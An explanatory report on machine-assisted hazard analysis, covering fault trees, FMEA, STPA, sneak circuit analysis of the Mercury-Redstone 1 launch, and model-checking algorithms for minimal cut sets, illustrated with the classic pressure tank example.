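# Listing a design's hidden failure paths by machine, and why the list is complete only relative to the model

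## What does it mean to list a design's failure paths by machine?

Hazard analysis means searching a design for ways it could cause harm, usually before anyone builds or uses it. Engineers apply it to aircraft, nuclear reactors, chemical plants and railways, and to the software that runs them. For a small system, they can do the work by hand with tables and diagrams. For larger systems, a computer program does part of the work. It takes a description of the design, checks combinations of events that no team would have time to check, and lists the ones that end in harm.

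The older methods came out of American missile and aerospace programmes in the early 1960s. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) recount in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that an early calculation for the Apollo project gave an unacceptably low probability of sending astronauts to the moon and bringing them back. Because of that result, NASA avoided numerical risk analysis and relied on qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry took up numerical risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In 1981 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Fault Tree Handbook*, the standard text on one of the main techniques.

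### Hazards, faults and failure paths

A hazard is a state of a system that leads to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, define it in nearly these words and count death, injury, property damage, pollution, a failed mission and a lost reputation as harm. The textbook chapter *Objects, Properties, Relations, Assertions* gives the example of a car whose brakes do not respond to the driver. The car is in a hazardous state even on an empty road, where there may be no accident, just as it is with a wall straight ahead, where an accident is certain.

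The words "fault" and "failure" are more confusing because authors use them differently. For Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, in the *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), a failure is a part not doing its job, such as a relay (an electrically operated switch) that stays open when it receives the voltage that should close it. A fault is anything undesirable in the state of a part at a given time. If the relay closes at the wrong moment because another part sent it a signal, that is a fault but not a failure. They also give an example from the American Civil War, in which General Beauregard sent an officer a message and then two amendments, each by a different mounted messenger. All three messengers arrived, but in the wrong order, which harmed the conduct of the battle. More recent work on automated analysis tends to define the words differently. In Habermaier, Knapp and colleagues (2016), *Fault-Aware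 Modeling and Specification for Efficient Formal Safety Analysis*, a fault puts a component into a wrong internal state, and a failure occurs when that state shows on the outside. This report uses "fault" in the handbook's wide sense.

The top event is the unwanted outcome whose causes an analysis looks for. It is usually a hazard or the accident it leads to. A machine search is meant to find latent failure paths, which are sequences of events or interactions that the design permits, that end in a hazard, and that nobody has noticed yet.

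A path may need only one broken part. In one of the handbook's small examples, a reactor receives its water through a single valve, with two pumps side by side behind it. If the valve sticks closed, the water stops. If one pump stops, the other keeps the water flowing, so the pumps cut off the water only if both fail.

A combination of parts can also be harmful when every part works as its designers intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) collects cases of this. A car rental company in coastal Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars, nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. In another case, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and fired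 a dummy missile. Apparently unknown to everyone involved, the software was programmed to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead.

Some accidents involve both a broken part and a flaw in the design. Leveson and Thomas also describe an airliner's lithium-ion battery that malfunctioned in 2013. The aircraft had a system for blowing smoke out through its cooling ducts, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, and the valves could not move.

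Division of labour is a common reason such paths stay hidden. As a young man, one of the handbook's authors worked on drawings for minesweepers in an office with separate sections for hull, wiring and plumbing. Each section's drawing looked fine by itself, but when someone finally drew a composite plan of the gyro room, it showed that a drain from the deck above would stop the door from opening properly.

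### Four methods

Fault tree analysis works backwards from an outcome. The analyst chooses one top event, for instance that a reactor's containment spray gives no water on demand, and writes down what could immediately cause it. The analyst then traces each of those causes back in the same way, stopping at basic faults that they decide not to explain further. The resulting diagram is the fault tree. An OR gate joins events of which any one is enough, and an AND gate joins events that must all occur. Besides the top event, the method needs a description of how the system works and how its components can fail. It produces the tree and, using algebra well suited to computers, the minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a set of faults that can cause the top event but no longer can if any fault is removed. The definition uses "can" rather than "will" because the faults may also need some condition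 in the environment before they do harm, as Bozzano (2017) points out in *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems*. Each tree covers only one top event, but according to the handbook, three trees gave a complete overview of the Minuteman missile.

Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, works in the opposite direction, from the part to the effect. It starts with a list of components and the ways each can fail, and produces a table of each failure's effect on the whole system. Vesely and colleagues illustrate it with two amplifiers in parallel. If one fails "open", the other still carries the signal, but if one fails "short", the whole system goes down. In their example, 90 per cent of failures are open and 5 per cent are shorts. The remaining 5 per cent are spread over 28 other modes, which they mark as critical to be on the safe side. An ordinary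 FMEA takes failures one at a time. Vesely and colleagues also describe an extension to pairs, which they consider feasible only for fairly simple systems.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, treats safety as a control problem. The analyst draws a diagram of the controllers in a system, human and automatic, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify the unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could lead to a loss. A control action is unsafe if, in a given context, giving it, not giving it, giving it at the wrong time, or applying it for the wrong duration leads to a hazard. For example, deploying thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, is dangerous in the air, but failing to deploy them on the ground can be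 dangerous too. Leveson and Thomas report a landing on a very wet runway where the software did not detect that the aircraft was down, so the pilots could not deploy the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end. From the losses, the hazards and the control diagram, the analyst produces a list of unsafe control actions and scenarios that explain them, which need not involve a broken part.

Model checking requires the most exact input of the four. Engineers write a formal model that defines the system's possible states, its possible starting states, and the steps it may take between states. They also specify a property that should always hold, such as that the tank never ruptures. A program then searches every state the model can reach and returns either a proof that the property holds or a trace, which is a step-by-step run that violates it. For safety analysis, engineers usually model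 the normal behaviour and then add faults as extra steps the system may take. Habermaier and colleagues work with a technique called Deductive Cause Consequence Analysis, which uses a model checker to find every minimal combination of faults that can cause a given hazard. The search derives from the model how a fault in one component spreads to others, whereas some other automated methods need an explicit description of the spread.

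### What people supply

All four methods need people to supply a system model, a fault model and a list of unwanted outcomes. The system model describes the parts, the connections, the rules of behaviour and the assumptions about the surroundings. The fault model is the part of that description that lists the ways each component may fail. STPA does not start from broken parts, but its fixed list of ways a command can be unsafe serves a similar purpose. The computer uses these inputs to search for failure paths and list them.

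The analyst first chooses the system's boundary. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a telephone on a desk, where the system could also include the line to the wall, the junction box on the pole and the exchange. The telephone alone is enough for investigating a faint bell, but static requires a much wider boundary. The analyst also chooses an inner boundary, which Vesely and colleagues call the limit of resolution, by deciding whether to stop at the handset or go down to its screws. Both decisions depend partly on time and money. For example, the upper atmosphere affects television reception, but someone with a poor picture does better to study the angle of the roof antenna.

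The fault model also includes only selected faults. Bozzano writes that fault tree analysis looks for causes among faults the analysts have already identified, and according to the handbook, a tree covers only the faults the analyst judges most credible. Analysts also select which outcomes to consider, and a guide to STPA from Eclipse, the open-source software foundation, advises them to record any losses they have deliberately left out.

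*Objects, Properties, Relations, Assertions* shows how much can be left out at this stage without anyone making a mistake. It starts from a labelled drawing of a chemical tank with pipes for steam, hydrocarbon and catalyst, and lists 18 objects: the tank, its pipes and valves, a sensor and the contents. The drawing has no joints, screws or surface coatings, so the list has none either. One weak riveted joint could make a real tank burst at a pressure that a sound tank would withstand, but no reasoning from those 18 objects will identify that accident.

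### The pressure tank

A simpler tank has become the standard example in this field. Vesely and colleagues used it to teach fault trees, NASA's 2002 handbook again devoted a chapter to it, and Habermaier and colleagues rebuilt it for model checking. It is small enough to work through by hand, which makes it good for comparing methods.

A pump takes 60 seconds to fill the tank with fluid from a reservoir. A pressure switch senses when the tank is full and cuts the power to the pump. An outlet valve then drains the tank, the pressure switch closes again, and the next cycle begins. If the pressure switch fails to act, a timer should stop the pump after 60 seconds of continuous running. The hazard is that the tank ruptures. The outlet valve is not a relief valve, so it does not protect against excess pressure.

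In the original version, the control system is a circuit of switches and relays. An operator briefly presses a switch, S1, which sends power to a relay, K1. K1 then holds itself closed and passes power to a second relay, K2, which switches on the pump motor. When the tank is full, the pressure switch opens, K2 loses power and the pump stops. The timer starts counting when K1 closes, and in normal operation it returns to zero each time the pressure switch opens. If it reaches 60 seconds, it cuts the power to K1, which shuts down the whole system.

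The handbook openly makes several simplifying assumptions. The reservoir is infinitely large, the tank takes no time to drain, and pipes and wires never fail. The analysis does not break down the components named in the drawing any further. Under the handbook's rule against miracles, the analysis also assumes that the tank always ruptures after more than 60 seconds of pumping, even though a real tank might survive by luck. The top event is "rupture of pressure tank after the start of pumping".

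Habermaier and colleagues replace the relays with a single controller that receives signals from a sensor and a timer. Their fault model contains four faults: the sensor fails to report that the tank is full, the sensor fails to report that the tank is empty, the timer fails to signal that the time is up, and the pump fails to pump.

### Two questions about the list

Even a program may not be able to search everything in such a model. Vesely and colleagues thought that for most systems it was "simply impossible" to identify every hazard and every failure mode, singly and in combination. They were discussing tables that people fill in, which are limited by time, money and staff. A program can check more combinations than people can, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts.

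The other question is whether the model contains everything that matters. In an example calculation from the handbook, an analyst draws the model's boundary to include only events with a probability of about one in a thousand or more. The designers then duplicate the parts inside it, so that the system fails only if two such events coincide, which lowers the calculated probability of failure to one in a million. But events outside the boundary, with a probability of about one in ten thousand, are now the main risk. They make the system a hundred times less safe than the calculation suggests, and a more thorough search inside the boundary would not change that.

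An incomplete list may still be useful. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but argue that thorough hazard analysis can prevent whole classes of accident. Some protections do not depend on the list, such as lifeboats, which a ship can carry even if nobody has worked out every way it might sink.

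## How did computers first search circuits for unintended paths?

Sneak circuit analysis was an early method that used a computer for part of the search. Boeing developed it for NASA's Apollo programme in the late 1960s. It looks for paths through an electrical system that trigger an unwanted function, or block a wanted one, while every component works properly. It starts from the wiring, whereas fault tree analysis starts from an outcome and FMEA starts from a broken part.

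### The launch of Mercury-Redstone 1

On 21 November 1960 NASA tried to launch Mercury-Redstone 1, an uncrewed test of the rocket and capsule meant to carry the first American astronauts. According to *MR-1*, a chapter of NASA's history of Project Mercury, the rocket rose four or five inches, the engine shut down, and the rocket settled back on its fins. The escape tower, a small rocket for pulling the capsule clear in an emergency, then flew to 4,000 feet without the capsule. Three seconds later the capsule began to release its parachutes. The rocket stood on the pad with its destruct system armed and the main parachute hanging from the capsule, where a high wind could have caught the parachute and blown the rocket over.

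Two days later NASA had a likely explanation. A plug in the rocket's tail pulled out about an inch after liftoff. By design, one of its two prongs came out about half an inch before the other. On this launch the gap lasted 21 milliseconds. During that time the rocket had no connection to electrical ground, and a relay had just enough time to close and send the normal engine cutoff signal. The capsule then went through its normal sequence for the end of powered flight, which includes jettisoning the escape tower.

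Boeing's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Handbook* (1970) traces the current through a circuit that NASA supplied as the original example of a sneak circuit. Boeing does not name the launch, and its diagram has two separate umbilicals (cables between the rocket and the pad) instead of two prongs, but the failure is broadly the same. One relay coil in the circuit turns the engine on, and another cuts it off.

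1. Before liftoff, current flows through the engine-on coil to a junction that both coils share, and then through the first umbilical to ground.
2. The other end of the cutoff coil runs through the second umbilical to the launch abort switch. Setting the switch to "abort" sends current through the cutoff coil to the shared junction, which stops the engine. In its safe position, the switch connects the line to ground, so that stray voltages cannot stop the engine by accident.
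3. At liftoff, the first umbilical pulls out before the second. Current from the engine-on coil still reaches the junction, but its usual way to ground has gone.
4. The current flows backwards through the cutoff coil, along the second umbilical and through the abort switch to the safety ground. This can be enough to operate the cutoff coil and stop the engine.

The designers added this circuit's safety ground to prevent accidental aborts, but it completes a path that causes one even when no part breaks.

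Time's *Lead-Footed Mercury* reported NASA's spokesmen as saying that this was the first time in 60 Redstone firings that one plug had come out 20 milliseconds after the other. NASA's history attributes the failure to the length of that gap rather than to a defective plug. Ordinary Redstone missiles were lighter and left the pad faster, so their prongs separated more quickly, which engineers reasoned had prevented the failure before. Checks on the pad could not have revealed the problem, because the relay closed wrongly only when the rocket had lost its ground connection. For the next attempt, the engineers added a longer ground cable that would stay attached until all the plugs were out. They also changed the circuit so that no cutoff signal could reach the capsule during the first 130 seconds of thrust.

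### Four kinds of sneak

NASA set up a sneak circuit task for the Apollo spacecraft in early 1968. Boeing recalls that at first "not even an accurate definition of a sneak circuit" existed. The team defined it as a path with a hidden electrical condition that causes an unwanted function or inhibits a wanted one. The condition arises from an unnoticed link between stimulus and response, so the path can cause a failure even when every component works. The definition also covers what operators see and do, so a circuit can count as a sneak because it misleads someone.

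Boeing sorted sneaks into four kinds, and NASA's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Guideline for Electromechanical Systems* (1995) uses the same four:

- A sneak path lets current flow along an unexpected route, as in the launch example.
- Sneak timing starts or blocks a function at an unexpected time. In one of Boeing's examples, independent controls can send a motor opposing commands, which makes it cycle continuously.
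- A sneak indication gives a false or ambiguous reading. Boeing's example is a lamp connected to two valves that lights up when either one closes, so it cannot confirm that both are closed.
- A sneak label leads an operator to use the wrong control. For instance, the label on a circuit breaker may name one function when the breaker can power a whole group of circuits.

### From wire lists to network trees

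The computer's main input was a wire list. Each entry gave the two points a wire connected, usually pins on plugs or terminals. Manufacturers often already had these lists on computer tape because they built the cables from them. People had to find the connections inside each equipment box in the detailed schematics and type them in by hand.

Engineers normally study a system with integrated schematics, which show a whole function from power to ground on one drawing. Boeing avoided relying on these because people drew them from the manufacturing data when they had time, and small mistakes or missed changes could invalidate an analysis. The schematics also tended to leave out wires and replace real circuits with simplified equivalents. The detailed records were more accurate but usually too numerous for an engineer to trace by eye.

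Boeing's Automated Sneak Program did this tracing. It merged the wire list with the typed-in connections, gave each connection a numeric code, and strung the codes together wherever one connection led to another. It listed every complete circuit path it found and any wires that ended nowhere. It then grouped related paths into sets, each describing one network tree, a simplified diagram with power at the top and ground at the bottom. Between them are switches, diodes (which let current through in only one direction) and loads, such as motors and lamps. The program also printed a cross-reference between trees, because a relay coil in one tree may operate contacts in another without any wire joining them.

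In 1970 analysts sketched the trees from the program's printed reports, reducing a circuit that might cover many pages of drawings to one small sheet. They first drew every switch as closed in all its positions at once so that every possible path would appear, even though a real switch often cannot be in two positions at the same time. They then opened switches selectively to separate the real circuits from the impossible ones.

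They also copied the tree for each way of operating the system, such as normal, backup and emergency. They did not go through every combination of switch settings, which Boeing's instructions forbid in capital letters. So although the computer traced all the paths, people chose which operating conditions to examine in detail.

### Patterns and clues

The analyst next looks at each node, which is a point where branches of the tree meet, and matches it to a standard pattern. Boeing had three basic patterns in 1970. By 1995 NASA listed five:

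| Pattern | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Single line | One route from power to ground, with no node |
| Ground dome | A node with more than one route to ground |
| Power dome | A node with more than one route to power |
| Combination dome | A ground dome and a power dome together |
| H | Two lines from power to ground, joined by a crossbar |

The H pattern is the most troublesome because current in its crossbar can flow in either direction, depending on which switches are open. In the launch example, the cutoff coil is the crossbar, and the early loss of the first umbilical reverses the current through it.

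For each pattern, the analyst has a list of clues, which are questions to ask about the circuit. At a power dome, for example, the analyst asks whether the switches could connect two sources of different voltage. Boeing's example is a tree that can accidentally join a 28-volt source to a 14-volt source. At a ground dome, the analyst asks whether all the ground points are at the same voltage. The lists get longer and more complicated from one pattern to the next, and the list for the H has more than 60 clues.

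NASA attributes almost half of critical sneak circuits to the H pattern. It says this is because an H contains more power sources, returns, loads and switches than the other patterns. NASA does not say how many cases it based this proportion on. The proportion may also partly reflect the method, since analysts ask more questions about an H and so have more chances to find something wrong.

A circuit that matches a clue may have a problem. To find out whether it does, the analyst checks it against the latest drawings, the equipment as built and the way crews operate it. If it does, the analyst reports the problem's effect on the system and recommends a correction.

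### Results on Apollo and after

By July 1970 the Apollo analysis had found more than 60 sneak circuits. Boeing reports that changes to crew procedures could prevent most of them without new wiring. The analysis also found many errors in the schematics. Over the next few years Boeing applied the technique to the Skylab space station, the power system of the AWACS radar aircraft, and the train doors of the Bay Area Rapid Transit system in California.

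The Apollo figure shows that the method could find real problems in a design that many engineers had already studied. Nobody knows how many sneak circuits the spacecraft contained, so the detection rate is unknown. Boeing did not say how many of the 60 would have caused serious harm. It called the analysis "expensive, but worthwhile", arguing that a single sneak could cost more than the whole analysis. That is plausible for a crewed spacecraft, but Boeing gave no cost figures and was judging its own work.

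### What the program could not decide

People have to judge whether a traced path is unwanted, because that depends on what the circuit is supposed to do. A wire list can contain the whole route through the engine cutoff coil, but it does not record that the engine must keep running at liftoff. People use the clues to see where to apply such knowledge. Boeing considered knowledge of the circuit's function and operation essential at this stage.

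The clues came from experience. Boeing's team noticed, for instance, that unusual switch settings connecting two power sources often led to sneaks, and made this a clue. Clue lists were still built from past experience decades later, according to the *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a British manual on reliability and maintainability. This makes the search good at finding new examples of familiar problems. If a circuit goes wrong in a way that matches no clue, the analyst may overlook the path even if the computer lists it.

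The program is also limited by its input, because it can follow a connection only if someone has recorded it, and some important connections are easy to leave out or misrepresent. For example, a vehicle's metal structure often serves as electrical ground, and a network tree normally treats every point on it as being at zero volts. But the structure has some resistance, so one ground point can rise above zero, and the loads that depend on it no longer get their full voltage. Boeing included a clue for this problem because the tree alone would not show it.

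A wiring diagram also shows a plugged-in umbilical as a continuous connection. Boeing's instructions required analysts to treat umbilicals as switches because they disconnect during normal operation. Otherwise, the tree for the launch example would still contain the route through the cutoff coil, but the shared junction would always keep its usual path to ground, so the analyst would have no reason to suspect that the current could reverse. Even with the umbilicals treated as switches, the diagram did not show how much time would pass between the two disconnections, which depended on the shape of the plug and the weight of the rocket. The list of paths is therefore complete only relative to the connections and behaviour that people have put into the model.

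### Why it stayed a specialist technique

Sneak circuit analysis takes a lot of skilled labour. NASA's 1995 guideline says that it requires specialised training and, because of its high cost, recommends it only where the potential for a hazard is high. The contractor that developed the clue lists could also keep them proprietary, which was another obstacle. However, ECSS (2010), the European body for space standards, published a clue list that devotes more than 50 pages to electrical equipment and also covers hydraulics and Ada software. An earlier edition dates from 1997.

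NASA's *Sneak Circuit Analysis for Locating Wire Segments on Schematic Drawings* describes a Boeing program that went further than listing paths by testing each one against two criteria for a possible sneak. It printed the paths it flagged, and an engineer had to verify them on the drawings. But according to the release notice, which Public Domain Aeronautical Software reproduces, the program was not ready to use. The documentation was "massive" but did not conveniently explain how to prepare the input from schematics. Users had to study the manual and the code without training or technical help.

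Others tried to simplify the method. In 1989 the US Air Force's Rome Air Development Center published Miller's *Sneak Circuit Analysis for the Common Man*, whose title suggests that the technique was far from everyday engineering. A tool called SCAT ran on a personal computer and took its input directly from circuit design software, which removed much of the work of coding the drawings. But it accepted only components from a specified library and applied only some of the clues.

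By 2009, using computer tools for sneak circuit analysis was common industry practice, according to *Performance-Based Sneak Circuit Analysis (SCA) Requirements*, a standard published that year by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA). The standard covers hardware, software and operator actions, alone or in combination.

The analysis is hard to time, even with better software. NASA prefers analysts to start before the critical design review, when changes are still fairly cheap, but they cannot finish until the project has settled its drawings. By then, correcting a sneak may mean an expensive redesign. If they start early, however, any later change to the wiring can invalidate the work they have already done.

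## How do fault-tree generators and model checkers produce the list?

In sneak circuit analysis, the program traced the paths and people judged which ones were harmful. Later methods automate part of that judgement. Engineers define the top event as precisely as the design, so a program can check whether a combination of faults leads to it. It then lists the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of faults that can cause the top event.

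Engineers can get this list in two ways. They can write down how each component passes failures on to the next, and a tool traces the connections back from the top event. Or they can describe how the components behave with and without faults, and a model checker computes how the failures spread.

### Writing down how failures spread

*Architectural Modeling and Analysis for Safety Engineering* (Stewart, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches using an aircraft's wheel brakes. It describes the brakes in AADL, the Architecture Analysis and Design Language, a standard notation originally designed for aircraft electronics. In a simplified version, a sensor measures the position of the brake pedal, a control unit turns the measurement into a command, and a valve applies hydraulic pressure to the wheels.

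An extension of AADL called the error annex lets engineers add failures to this description. For the brakes, they could write:

- The sensor can produce an error called "NoService".
- If the control unit receives "NoService", it produces "NoValue".
- If the valve receives "NoValue", it also produces "NoValue", so the wheels get no pressure.

A tool can join these entries into a fault tree. It starts from the top event, no pressure at the wheels, and looks up the entry for the valve. It then follows the connection into the valve back to the control unit, whose entry leads back to the sensor. It adds AND and OR gates where several errors can affect the same output, and then calculates the minimal cut sets from the finished tree.

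HiP-HOPS, another tool for analysing system models, needs the same kind of information. According to Habermaier and colleagues, it is faster than tools based on model checking, but engineers have to describe how faults pass between components.

Writing that description is a lot of work, and Stewart and colleagues warn that the entries can become complex enough to cause mistakes. The error names are only labels. "NoService" does not include the value that the faulty sensor sends, so the tool cannot calculate how the control unit would respond. An engineer has to work this out first and write it down, and any effect the engineer overlooks will be missing from the fault tree.

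### Adding faults to a model of behaviour

Stewart and colleagues developed an alternative, the safety annex, in which a fault changes what a component does. Normally, the sensor's output equals the pedal's position, but with a "stuck at zero" fault, the output is always zero. Nobody has to write down how this failure passes through the control unit. The unit receives a zero and acts as if the pilot had not pressed the pedal, so the valve applies no pressure. The model checker then finds a violation of the requirement that pressing the pedal must produce pressure.

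The comparison comes from the developers of one of the two methods, but Habermaier and colleagues agree that model checking saves this work. They also point out that every added fault makes the search harder.

*The FSAP/NuSMV-SA Safety Analysis Platform*, by Bozzano and Villafiorita, describes a tool that adds the faults automatically. It combines a model checker, NuSMV, with an interface for safety engineers. Their teaching example is a small circuit in which two components each pass on one bit. A third component adds the two bits and keeps only the last binary digit, so 1 plus 1 gives 0.

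An engineer chooses faults for this circuit from a library. A component's output can stick at a fixed value, become random, glitch briefly or invert. If the engineer chooses inversion for one of the bits, the tool adds a variable that records whether the fault has occurred. The output is normal while the variable is "no failure". Once the variable changes to "inverted", the component gives the opposite output from then on. The change may happen at any step or never, so the model checker has to consider all the possible timings.

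The top event in this example is that both input bits are 0 but the sum is not. The tool finds three faults that can each cause this event alone: the sum sticks at 1, the first bit is inverted, or the second bit is inverted.

Habermaier and colleagues use a similar approach in their tool S#, where engineers write the model in the programming language C#. The pressure tank's sensor has a function that compares the pressure with a maximum and returns "true" when the tank is full. To add the fault, the engineer writes a second version that always returns "false", which the tool uses when the fault is active.

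Adding a fault must not change how the model behaves while the fault is absent. Habermaier and colleagues formally require that new faults add behaviour without removing any, and that the system can reach the added behaviour only through one of those faults. Without this condition, a run with no faults might differ from the original design's behaviour.

Bozzano and Villafiorita tested their tool with the Italian aircraft manufacturer Alenia on a system that drives an aircraft's hydraulic and electrical equipment. Their first model was a block diagram in which each block either worked or did not. Later versions represented physical quantities as whole numbers within a range and described the computers more realistically. One version added mechanical forces that act backwards, so that a failed engine could affect components earlier in the chain. An engineer who records only how failures pass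 forwards would leave out such effects.

A behavioural model can leave out some failure paths too. Stewart and colleagues' example aircraft has two hydraulic pumps, one of them a backup. If both were in the same compartment, an explosion could destroy them together, although no signal passes between them. The safety annex therefore also lets engineers write such links by hand, much as the error annex does.

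A component that sends the same value to several others may fail so that some receive the right value and others a wrong one. Stewart and colleagues modelled this with four computers that exchange identification numbers. Their tool adds an extra node to each outgoing connection, and any of these nodes may corrupt its copy of the message. One such fault could violate the requirement that every computer sees the correct numbers. The researchers then added a second round of messages, in which each computer reports what it received from the others. With this change, the model checker proved that the working computers always agree if there is one such fault, but can disagree if there are two. This fits the known theory, which requires at least seven computers to withstand two faults.

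AltaRica, a modelling language made for safety analysis, is hard to assign to either approach. Stewart and colleagues contrast it with their own method because an AltaRica model is separate from the design model. But Habermaier and colleagues group it with the tools that use model checking, and Bozzano and Villafiorita report that NuSMV checked an automatically translated AltaRica model of the Airbus A320's hydraulics.

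### Exact definitions

Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Efficient Anytime Techniques for Model-Based Safety Analysis*, give formal definitions of the list that the model checker has to produce. They describe the system as a transition system, ⟨V, F, I, T⟩, which has four parts:

- V is the set of state variables. For the pressure tank, these could include whether the pump is running, how many seconds it has run, and whether the tank has ruptured.
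- F is the set of fault variables, which is a subset of V. Each one is true while its fault is present.
- I is the initial condition. For example, the pump is off and the tank is intact.
- T is the transition relation, which defines the steps the system may take. For example, if the pump is running and nothing stops it, the number of seconds increases by one.

A state assigns a value to every variable. A trace is a sequence of states, s₀, s₁, …, sₖ, where s₀ satisfies the initial condition and the transition relation allows every step. The top event is a formula about the variables, such as "the tank has ruptured".

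A set of faults C is a *cut set* if there is a trace that meets two conditions:

1. The top event is true in the last state, sₖ.
2. A fault belongs to C if and only if it is true in at least one state of the trace.

A cut set is *minimal* if no proper subset of it is also a cut set.

The second condition includes every fault that occurs on the way to the failure, even if the fault is brief or makes no difference. If the tank ruptures in a trace where the sensor, the timer and an irrelevant part all fail, the three faults form a cut set. That set is not minimal if the sensor and timer faults are enough to cause the rupture.

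Deductive Cause Consequence Analysis (DCCA), the technique behind S#, uses a slightly different definition. It calls a set of faults critical if the hazard can occur without any fault outside the set, even if some faults inside the set do not occur either. For the same model, both definitions give the same minimal sets, because a minimal set contains no fault that the hazard does not need.

Habermaier (2017), in *Design Time and Run Time Formal Safety Analysis using Executable Models*, proves that a list of this kind is complete for its model, meaning that the hazard cannot occur if engineers prevent at least one fault in every minimal set. If the hazard still occurred, the set of all the faults that had occurred by then would be critical, so it would contain a minimal set whose faults had all occurred. This contradicts the assumption that engineers had prevented at least one of them.

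### Searching in layers

FSAP/NuSMV-SA applies the definitions fairly directly. It begins with the initial states, adds every state one step away, and repeats this until no new states appear. It then keeps only the states where the top event is true and deletes all the variables except the fault variables. This leaves the combinations of faults that can accompany the top event, which the program reduces to the minimal ones. The drawback is that it must calculate all the reachable states before it can list a single cut set.

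Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues instead search in layers, starting with small sets of faults. Their program is part of a later safety analysis tool called xSAP. In its basic form, it works like this:

1. Start with an empty list and a limit of one fault.
2. Look for a trace that reaches the top event without exceeding the limit.
3. Add the faults in this trace to the list as a cut set. Block this set and every larger set that contains it.
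4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such trace is left.
5. Remove the limit and check whether any combination that is not blocked can still reach the top event. If a proof shows that none can, stop.
6. Otherwise, raise the limit by one and go back to step 2.

Step 3 saves a great deal of work. Ten possible faults give 1,024 combinations, including the one with no faults. If one fault is enough to cause the top event, blocking every set that contains it removes 512 of them. This assumes that an extra fault never prevents the top event.

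Kromodimoeljo and Lindsay (2015), in *Automatic Generation of Minimal Cut Sets*, use a similar search but start with a limit of zero faults, which checks the design without faults first. They also sketch a proof that the search is correct. By the time the program looks for sets of three faults, it has already found every minimal set of up to two faults and blocked all the larger sets that contain one. Any set of three it finds must therefore be minimal. When the search finds nothing more, every cut set that is not on the list contains one that is.

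Searching for the shortest traces first can be inefficient, even though these are often easier to find. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues give an example in which any one of several faults can cause the top event, but a single fault takes a long time to do so and larger groups of faults do it faster. A search for the shortest traces therefore finds the large groups first. With ten faults, it could go through 1,023 combinations to arrive at a list of ten single faults, while the layered search finds those ten directly.

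Kromodimoeljo and Lindsay tried their method on a model of the Airbus A320's hydraulics, which has three separate lines (yellow, green and blue). The top event is that fewer than two of them are working. The model's 11 possible faults give 2,048 combinations. The program reduced these to 21 minimal cut sets: five pairs, ten sets of three and six sets of four, so no single fault in the model could cause the top event.

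One of the sets of four consists of failures in the second engine, the unit that transfers power between hydraulic lines, and the electric pumps for the blue and yellow lines. In the trace for this set, only the green line is still working. To identify such a set, the program gives each fault a flag that starts as false, becomes true when the fault occurs, and stays true even if the component recovers. At the end of the trace, the program reads off the flags that are true.

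### How the program searches so many states

The layered search must find traces and prove that none are left. Programs use three main techniques for this.

A *binary decision diagram*, or BDD, is a compact chart of yes-or-no questions about the variables. One chart can represent a huge set of states, and the program can calculate the next step for all of them at once. FSAP/NuSMV-SA uses BDDs to find every reachable state. This search covers traces of any length, so it can also show that the top event is unreachable. But the charts can become too large in models with many variables.

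*Bounded model checking* looks for traces up to a fixed length. For example, the program may check whether the tank can rupture within 70 steps. It turns this question into one long logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. If the solver finds some, they describe a trace that ends in a rupture. If it finds none, the tank might still rupture at step 71. Bounded model checking can therefore find cut sets but cannot by itself show that the list is complete. Some earlier programs found as many cut sets as possible this way and then used BDDs to find the rest.

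*IC3* can prove that no trace of any length reaches the top event. It tries to build a condition, called an inductive invariant, that meets three requirements:

- The condition is true in every initial state.
- If it is true in one state, it is true in every state that can come next.
- The top event cannot happen in any state where it is true.

Suppose the pressure tank's timer always works. A suitable condition is that the pump has never run for more than 60 seconds at a time. This is true at the start, and the timer keeps it true by stopping the pump at 60 seconds. The tank ruptures only after more than 60 seconds of pumping, so it never ruptures. The program can prove this without following the tank through every possible cycle. If the top event is reachable, IC3 instead finds a trace that leads to it.

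Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues adapted IC3 to their search in several ways. For instance, their solver first assumes that every fault is absent and adds a fault only when the trace requires it, which makes unnecessary faults less common in the results. This took about 20 lines of code. They also reuse the invariant that the program builds at each layer to rule out small sets of faults. Sometimes this invariant is strong enough to rule out all the larger sets too, and the program can then stop without running the separate check in step 5.

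### The pressure tank

The pressure tank shows the whole search on a small scale. Two of the four faults in Habermaier and colleagues' model matter for a rupture: the sensor never reports that the tank is full, and the timer, which is the backup, never fires. There are four combinations:

| Sensor never reports full | Timer never fires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The sensor's signal stops the pump. |
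| Yes | No | The pump keeps running until the timer stops it. |
| No | Yes | The sensor's signal stops the pump before the timer is needed. |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing stops the pump, and the tank ruptures. |

Only the last combination is a cut set. It is also minimal, because the tank does not rupture if either fault is absent.

The model checker reaches this result by following the states. For the first 56 seconds of pumping, the two faults make no difference. The sensor should then report that the tank is full. If it does not, the pump keeps running unless the timer stops it. If the timer also fails, the pressure keeps rising until the tank ruptures.

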